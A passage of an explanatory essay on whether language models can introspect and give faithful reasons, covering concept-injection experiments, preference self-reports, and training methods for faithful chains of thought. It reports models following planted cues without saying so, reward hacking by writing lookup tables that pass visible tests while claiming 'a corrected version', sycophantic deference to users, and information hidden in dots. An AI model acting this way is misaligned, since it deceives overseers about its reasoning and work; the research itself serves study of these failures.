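Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The 20% is a best case, measured at the layer (about two thirds of the way through the network) and injection strength that worked best of the many Lindsey tried. The model usually didn't notice weak injections, and very strong ones made it talk only about the concept. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

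Lindsey checked several less interesting explanations. The injections might make the model answer yes more often, but they didn't do so on unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model might also claim to detect a thought because that gives it a chance to talk about the concept. He therefore let it name any concept if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18%.

These tests provide some support only for the detection and the concept's name. Claude also described the thoughts as overly intense or standing out unnaturally, but Lindsey warns that it may have made up these descriptions.

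In the experiment most relevant to reasons for choices, Lindsey made the model's reply begin with "bread", which didn't fit the conversation, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said it had been an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. The text of the conversation was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations and not only on how odd the word looked.

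The participants who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen were in a similar position, but most of them didn't notice the switch, while Claude can notice one at least sometimes. Claude can also be wrong about its intentions, since injecting the pattern for "bread" was enough to make it claim a word that Lindsey had written.

### Detecting a thought or detecting something odd

Singh and colleagues think that results like these establish less than they seem to. For introspection, they require second-order computation as well as privileged access. The model must represent something *about* its own state, such as "this answer was a guess", and not merely react to that state. Every output of a network depends on its activations, even when it classifies a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection.

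Researchers first looked at experiments in which a model sees sentences labeled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. This seems to require access to those activations, and models do it better than chance. But simple classifiers that saw only the words, before the network had processed them, did as well or better. When the researchers chose labels that didn't correlate with the sentences' meaning, a Llama model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label. Another study had models predict how strongly they would hold on to a fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" when the prompt claimed it was Rome. Classifiers that saw only pairs of names, such as "France" and "Rome", again matched or beat the models, so neither task demonstrates privileged access.

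This objection doesn't apply to concept injection, because the text stays the same. Singh and colleagues object instead that the model may only be detecting that something is odd. In Lindsey's trials, the model's state is unusual exactly when its activations have been altered. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations.

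Outsiders don't have the access needed to run this test on the Claude models. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, and Gemma-3-27B largely did. When the two possible answers were "injection" and "nothing", Llama and Qwen also reported an injection in many of the trials where only the prompt was strange, partly because the question offered no better answer. But when a third option for a manipulated prompt was added, all three models still failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Llama tended to answer "injection", and Qwen tended to answer "nothing".

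*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that answers some of these doubts. The prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model has to give that word's label or answer "none". They read only the first token of the answer, so the model can't pick up clues from its own text and no judge model has to interpret the reply.

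| Model | Right word named after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten words would be correct 10% of the time. The averages include some poor results. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection. The researchers also used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in preliminary tests, so the rates for arbitrary concepts would be lower.

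The researchers then found two small groups of attention heads, which are components of the network, that contribute to the answer. In the middle layers, 32 "gate" heads influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help select which word it names. In one experiment, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%.

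This study makes it hard to attribute such reports to clues in the text or to a general tendency to say yes, which wouldn't pick out the right word from ten. Sensitivity to any disturbance isn't enough to explain them either, because the models scored below chance with random patterns of the same size.

Two of the objections remain. Zou and colleagues didn't ask the models to distinguish an altered activation from a strange prompt. They did put the concept words into the text without an injection, and the models mostly failed to locate them, which suggests that an out-of-place word isn't enough to trigger a report. This only partly answers the objection, because a word in a list is a much weaker manipulation than telling a model that it is obsessed. They also argue that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection, provided that the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it in the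 right way, so the dispute is partly about what "introspection" means.

The objection about second-order computation also remains open. Two groups of heads could form a simple alarm with a pointer without representing the model's state *as* its state. Singh and colleagues give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number gets too large. The program would be accurate and have privileged access, but few people would call it introspective.

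A bank customer only needs the model's answer to depend reliably on what decided her application, whether or not the model has thoughts about its thoughts. The more serious gap is that a planted concept isn't a reason for a choice, so a model that can sometimes detect "dust" in its activations may still be unable to report that a name on a form lowered an applicant's score.

### The same parts for deciding and for reporting

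Atkinson and colleagues returned to preferences like Macbeth's and looked inside the models for signs of accurate self-reporting. An accurate report could come from the preferences that drive the choices, or from a separately learned description that happens to agree with them. If it comes from the preferences, deciding and reporting should use some of the same parts of the network.

Researchers trained Qwen3 models on choices only, using adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an otherwise unchanged network. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, began choosing well long before its reports became accurate.

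| Training steps | Correlation of choices with the intended weights | Correlation of reports with the weights in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A model can act on a preference well before it can report it. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports correlated negatively with the weights they actually used in choosing. The researchers can't explain this correlation.

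They then built 32 pairs of models. The two in a pair learned the preferences of the same new character from the same data, but one started from the early stage of training and the other from the late one. Both chose well. The researchers kept only pairs in which the late model's reports were very accurate (a correlation above 0.9) and the early model's were poor (below 0.3). For every part of the adapter, they estimated its importance for deciding and for reporting. This gives two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, which they compared with

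$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The result is 1 if deciding and reporting depend on the same parts in the same proportions, and 0 if they depend on entirely different parts.

The models that reported accurately averaged 0.34, and the inaccurate ones averaged 0.08. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered most for both deciding and reporting were in layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but deciding relied most on layer 49. The inaccurate models may have stored their preferences too late in the network for the parts that produce reports to use them.

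Two interventions support this explanation. In the first, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models that reported their preferences accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. In the second, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported its preferences badly, but let only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers change. This forced the model to store the preferences in early layers, and its reports became much more accurate.

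Comparing the pairs is less conclusive by itself, because all the accurate reporters started from the late stage and all the inaccurate ones from the early stage, so any other difference between the two stages could also have affected the similarity.

The measure doesn't require anyone to read the report, so in principle it would work for a report in an unknown language. At present it can distinguish only between groups of models. The accurate reporters' scores varied so much that one standard deviation below their average is 0.08, the same as the inaccurate reporters' average. A low score is therefore weak evidence about whether an individual model reports accurately. The researchers suggest that some of the accurate models with low scores may be correct confabulators, whose reports are right but don't come from the preferences behind their choices.

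The setting is also simple. There are five attributes, the weights just add up, and the preferences sit in a small adapter that the researchers trained. A bank's model that ranks applicants would have learned its preferences from enormous amounts of text, and there would be no list of correct weights to check its reports against. It is unknown whether the same signature appears in such a model.

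## Training models to give reasons that match their computation

Rewarding only correct answers does little to make chains of thought more faithful. Chen and colleagues found that under such training, the rate at which models mentioned planted cues soon levelled off. Training models to report on themselves worked better, at least for describing their preferences. Several groups have since tried to train the chain of thought itself to be faithful.

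### Teaching a model to admit a cue

The most direct method is to show the model chains of thought that include what influenced the answer. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that almost never mentioned cues. They collected questions where a cue had switched the model's answer. They then took the chains of thought the model had written when the cue was absent and had Claude 4 Sonnet add a statement that the cue had influenced the answer.

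One question was whether a federal court would strike down a state law against buying from companies that do business with Cuba. The original analysis led to option C, but a cue in the prompt suggested that the model had earlier chosen B. The edited chain kept much of the analysis, added that "this prompt feature is now influencing my analysis", and ended with B.

After this preparation came reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for following cues to wrong answers. Turpin and colleagues wanted to know how many of these reward hacks a reader of the chain would miss:

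$$\text{undetected} = (1 - \text{admission rate}) \times \text{rate of following the cue}.$$

Every version of the model learned to follow the cues at least 99% of the time, so the versions differed in what they wrote. The table covers only cues that the preparation hadn't included.

| Preparation | Chains that admit the cue | Undetected reward hacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 1% | 99% |
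| Training to admit cues | 94% | 6% |

Before the reinforcement learning, training the model to admit using cues had raised its admission rate from 8% to only 43%. The reward didn't depend on admissions, but if a model already tends to mention a cue when it follows one, the reward can strengthen both habits together.

The model may have learned only to mention planted cues. The preparation used two of the seven cues and the admissions spread to the other five, so the model learned more than two stock sentences. But all seven cues are items in the prompt that point to one of the options. The model might not admit to being influenced by an applicant's name, which doesn't point to an option and isn't added as a cue. The method also needs examples where researchers already know what influenced the answer, since otherwise they can't write the admission.

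The admission rate could also rise without the model's explanations becoming more faithful. After the reinforcement learning, the model followed nearly every cue, so it would nearly always be right if it automatically wrote "the cue influenced me" whenever it saw one. Even a correct admission may not describe how the cue influenced the model. Claude wrote the training examples without looking at the model's computation, much as the crowd workers wrote explanations for sentence pairs.

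### Rewarding chains that predict other answers

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a chain of thought for what it lets a reader predict, the idea behind simulatability. With planted cues, the method works as follows.

1. Give the model a question $x$ that contains a cue, and record its chain $r$ and answer $y$.
2. Remove the cue to get an altered question $x'$, and record the new answer $y'$.
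3. Have another language model, the simulator $g$, read $x$, $r$, $y$ and $x'$ and predict $y'$.
4. Train the model to make chains that led to a correct prediction more probable and the others less probable.

The basic score is

$$F = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(x, r, y, x') = y' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a chain scores 0, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. A second simulator sees the answer but not the chain. Training gives more weight to examples where seeing the chain turned a wrong prediction into a correct one, or the reverse. The model is also penalized if its chain attributes the answer to a cue that had no effect, because the simulator will then wrongly predict that the answer changes.

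One of the questions came from an internet forum. A woman ate the last doughnut even though her husband had said he would have it in the morning, and she teased him when he was disappointed. The model had to say whether this was morally unacceptable, and the user added, "I think the answer is no". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered yes without that line and no with it.

Before training, the model's chain described the act as minor and perhaps rude, and concluded that it was acceptable. The printed chain mentions the user's opinion, although Hase and Potts write that it doesn't. It gives no sign that the opinion mattered, so a simulator would expect the model to answer no without it too. After training, the model wrote that ignoring the husband's wishes was unacceptable and that it would answer yes, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". From this, a simulator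 can predict that the model would answer yes without the user's opinion.

Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. To score the simulator on cues, they used

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}},$$

where recall is the share of real influences it detects and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers it recognises as such. A simulator that never reported an influence would score 0, even if most answers were uninfluenced. For gpt-oss-120b, training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On sentence pairs that may or may not entail each other, recall rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%.

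Describing the test to the largest Qwen model in its prompt, without training, raised its score by about 11 points, compared with about 36 from training. The researchers' method also raised scores more than training on edited admissions in the style of Turpin and colleagues (27 points against 5), and it led to fewer false admissions. On cues left out of training, the largest and smallest Qwen models both scored 35% before training, and afterward the largest reached 70% and the smallest 61%.

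The gains were much smaller when a language model altered the questions in more general ways, such as reversing a question or asking about something closely related. Simulator accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four sets the chain wasn't responsible, because the simulator that saw only the answers improved just as much. There was no gain on a broad test of factual knowledge.

Training also barely helped with cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. The score rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. Training on cues didn't improve predictions for the general questions, or vice versa. In another experiment, the researchers put the cue in the altered question instead of the original, so the model had to anticipate it and ended up guessing which cue to discuss. This suggests that the method works best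 when the model can tell from the question which factor it will have to explain.

A correct prediction doesn't require a correct account of the computation. In another printed example, about arson, the trained model first argues for one answer and then defers to a Stanford professor, just as it defers to the user in the doughnut example. This formula is all the simulator needs to predict the answer. But before training, the professor's opinion may instead have made the argument for his answer seem stronger, as the metadata tag seemed to do in the question about electrical paths. "I was persuaded" and "I deferred" predict the same answer without the cue, so the reward can't distinguish between them. Training may also have changed the computation, so that the model now works out its own answer before deferring. To find out, researchers would have to look at its activations.

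### Sending the influence through the text

The two methods above reward or imitate particular texts. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, start with how information gets from the question $Q$ to the answer $A$. In a faithful chain, everything in the question that affects the answer should reach it through the chain of thought $C$. If a professor's opinion in the question changes the answer without affecting the chain, there is a direct path from question to answer. They require three properties.

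| Property | Meaning | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The chain determines the answer | The uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low |
| Completeness | Once the chain is known, the question adds nothing about the answer | The remaining shared information $I(Q; A \mid C)$ is close to 0 |
| Necessity | The model uses the chain | Changing $C$ changes $A$ |

They estimate sufficiency by giving the chain to a different model and measuring how uncertain it is about the answer. For the other two properties, one method uses attention masks, which stop the answer's tokens from reading part of the earlier text. Blocking the question leaves an answer based on the chain, and blocking the chain leaves one based on the question. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

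$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

where $p$ contains the normal probabilities of the possible answers and $q$ the probabilities under the mask.

Suppose a cue points to option D, while the chain of thought argues for B.

| What the answer's tokens can read | Probability of B | Probability of D | Divergence from normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and chain (normal) | 0.10 | 0.90 | – |
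| Chain only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| Question only | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The chain is far from complete, because blocking the question changes the answer a lot. It also wasn't necessary, since the answer hardly changes when the chain is blocked. If the chain were faithful, we would expect a large divergence from blocking the chain and a small one from blocking the question.

In practice the masks were unreliable. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four judge models rated Qwen3-8B as acknowledging the hint in 89.4% of these cases and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. But the mask-based measure of necessity was higher for the DeepSeek model. The measure of completeness was also erratic when a model was almost certain of its answer, as models often are after reinforcement learning.

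The researchers therefore relied mainly on gradients. They added up the answer's sensitivity to the question's tokens and, separately, to the chain's tokens, then calculated each sum as a share of the total. These shares and the measure of sufficiency ranked the two models as expected. This is weak evidence, because even a meaningless measure has a 50% chance of ranking two models correctly.

Jia and colleagues changed how a model's attempts altered its weights. They left the attempts and rewards as they were, and didn't reward models for scoring well on these measures. In one version, the training software blocked attention from the answer's tokens to the question while calculating the update. In the most successful version, only the chain's tokens contributed directly to the weight changes.

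They tried this on three tasks. In the first, a small Gemma model did arithmetic with a hint from "a Stanford professor" that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to follow the hint without saying so. All four versions of the altered training made the hint's value appear in its chain of thought much more often, and the best one also made the model more accurate when the hint was wrong.

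In the second task, models had to repair a faulty program and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. Instead of repairing it, they often wrote a lookup table with the expected result for each visible test. Almost all their solutions passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones. After ordinary training, the models almost never mentioned the table in their chain of thought. After three of the four altered versions of the training, they mentioned it much more often but kept cheating.

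The third task best addresses the worry about planted cues, because its training contained no hints. The researchers used the altered training to teach mathematics to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and added wrong hints to the questions only afterwards. The model followed the hints about as often as one with ordinary training, and was just as accurate without them. As ordinary training went on, the model became less likely to reveal that it was following a hint. With the altered training, the rate of explicit admissions stayed stable, and the rate of looser, implicit ones rose to about 90%.

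A chain that gives no reason can still satisfy all three measures. "The answer is D" is sufficient, and it is also complete and necessary if the model copies its answer from it. The count of hint mentions in the arithmetic task has a similar weakness, because it is based only on whether the hint's value appears. If the hint is 42, "so the result is 42" counts as a mention. Some of the printed chains from the programming task contain the lookup table but introduce it as "a corrected version" of the program. A reader who checks the code will notice the trick, but the stated justification is still false.

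Another gap is that the masks stop only the answer's tokens from attending to the question. The chain's tokens still attend to it, and their activations can carry information that their words don't express. DeepSeek and Kimi used rows of dots to carry information this way. A model could appear to rely on the words of its chain while relying on information a reader can't see.

### Rewarding the appearance of good reasoning

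Some researchers call reasoning "faithful" without requiring it to describe what caused the answer. In *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim for "observable" faithfulness, meaning that the text is logically valid, rests on evidence and agrees with the answer. A hospital's AI system could meet this standard by giving a textbook argument for a diagnosis it had based on a stamp on the X-ray.

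Their method rewards right answers together with two internal signals: how typical the model's final activations are, and how its uncertainty about the answer changes as it writes. It penalises uncertainty that jumps, swings back and forth or hardly changes. This may well discourage confused reasoning. But if a model gives the right answer a high probability from the start, its uncertainty will be low and flat throughout, so the training would penalise it and favour a chain in which confidence seems to build gradually. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learned, when training rewarded individual steps, to write convincing steps unconnected to the answer. Rewarding reasoning for looking good can therefore make it less informative.

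### Making answers agree with each other

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general framework for training of this kind. Ordinary training evaluates each answer separately, whereas many faults show up only when someone compares several answers. A model that praises an essay when the user likes it and criticises the same essay when the user doesn't may sound reasonable both times. They therefore want to maximise

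$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\bigr],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ is an ordinary training objective, such as giving correct answers. The function $\phi$ is 0 if the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to two related inputs are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

The same formula can compare a model's explanation with its behaviour. Suppose a model rejects an applicant and its chain of thought gives her lack of experience as the decisive reason. We add ten years of experience to her application and run the model again. If the model still rejects her, its explanation and behaviour disagree, and $\phi$ is −1.

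Training could remove the disagreement by changing the explanation to match the behaviour, or the behaviour to match the explanation. Pres and colleagues see uses for both. Changing the behaviour would make the model's stated reasons binding, as Uwe Peters thinks people's reasons are, but it wouldn't make the original explanation true.

The proposal is meant to cover much of the work already described, including Hase and Potts's method and the training on self-report. Its supporters argue that checking whether two answers fit together is often easier than writing the right answer, so language models could do the checking. They acknowledge that a model could satisfy the formula by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they keep the ordinary objective alongside it. They also cite experiments in which consistency training made models more inclined to tell users what they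 wanted to hear. They expect that consistency may sometimes reduce accuracy, but think the loss could be worthwhile where a model's decisions have serious consequences.

Even a perfect score would not rule out omissions. In the test for chains of thought, the researcher changes the factors that the chain named. If an applicant's experience and name both affected the decision but the chain named only her experience, changing her experience might reverse the decision as the chain implied, and $\phi$ would be 0. The test would reveal the name's effect only if the researcher changed the name too.

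### Systems that have to use the stated reason

Developers can build a model that must use its stated reasons to reach an answer, instead of training a model to report its reasons. A concept bottleneck model, a term that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has two stages. Given a photograph of a bird, the first stage scores each concept on a human-written list, such as "red eye" or "long white neck". The second stage predicts the species from these scores alone. A person who disagrees with the "red eye" score can correct it and see whether the predicted species changes.

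A score can still carry information about something other than the feature it is meant to measure. Suppose two species both lack a red eye, but the first stage tends to give one a red-eye score of 0.01 and the other 0.04 because their backgrounds differ. The second stage can learn to tell the species apart by this difference. A person reading the scores would see "no red eye" both times and not know that the background had decided the answer. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the difference, but it also discards real uncertainty about the eye and makes species with the same rounded scores indistinguishable.

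Camburu and colleagues' network chose a label from a written explanation alone. This lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, and the wording could reveal the label even if the argument was wrong. A system like this can pass a test that deletes or changes the explanation, because the explanation does determine the answer. But it can pass even when the answer came from the wording and not from the reason a reader would take from the explanation.

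Programs leave less room for hidden meanings. The model translates the question into a short program, which ordinary software runs to get the answer, as in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Qing Lyu and colleagues (2023). For the Huhulians and their televisions, the program would multiply 0.30 by 0.24. Changing 0.24 to 0.20 must give 6%, because the software can't correct the number without showing it, as a language model might. Running the program also avoids arithmetic mistakes, so the method needn't reduce accuracy in calculations like this one.

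When a model writes a program and software runs it, the program is guaranteed to have produced the answer, but the model may not have had a good reason to write that program. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's result, it could have written a program that sets the cosine to 0.8 and multiplies it by 5. The software would have returned 4, and the user's influence would still have been hidden. Requiring the program to calculate the cosine itself would prevent this, but there is no such function for assessing a job application. The model would have to supply a number for each candidate's suitability, and the program would not show where that number came from.
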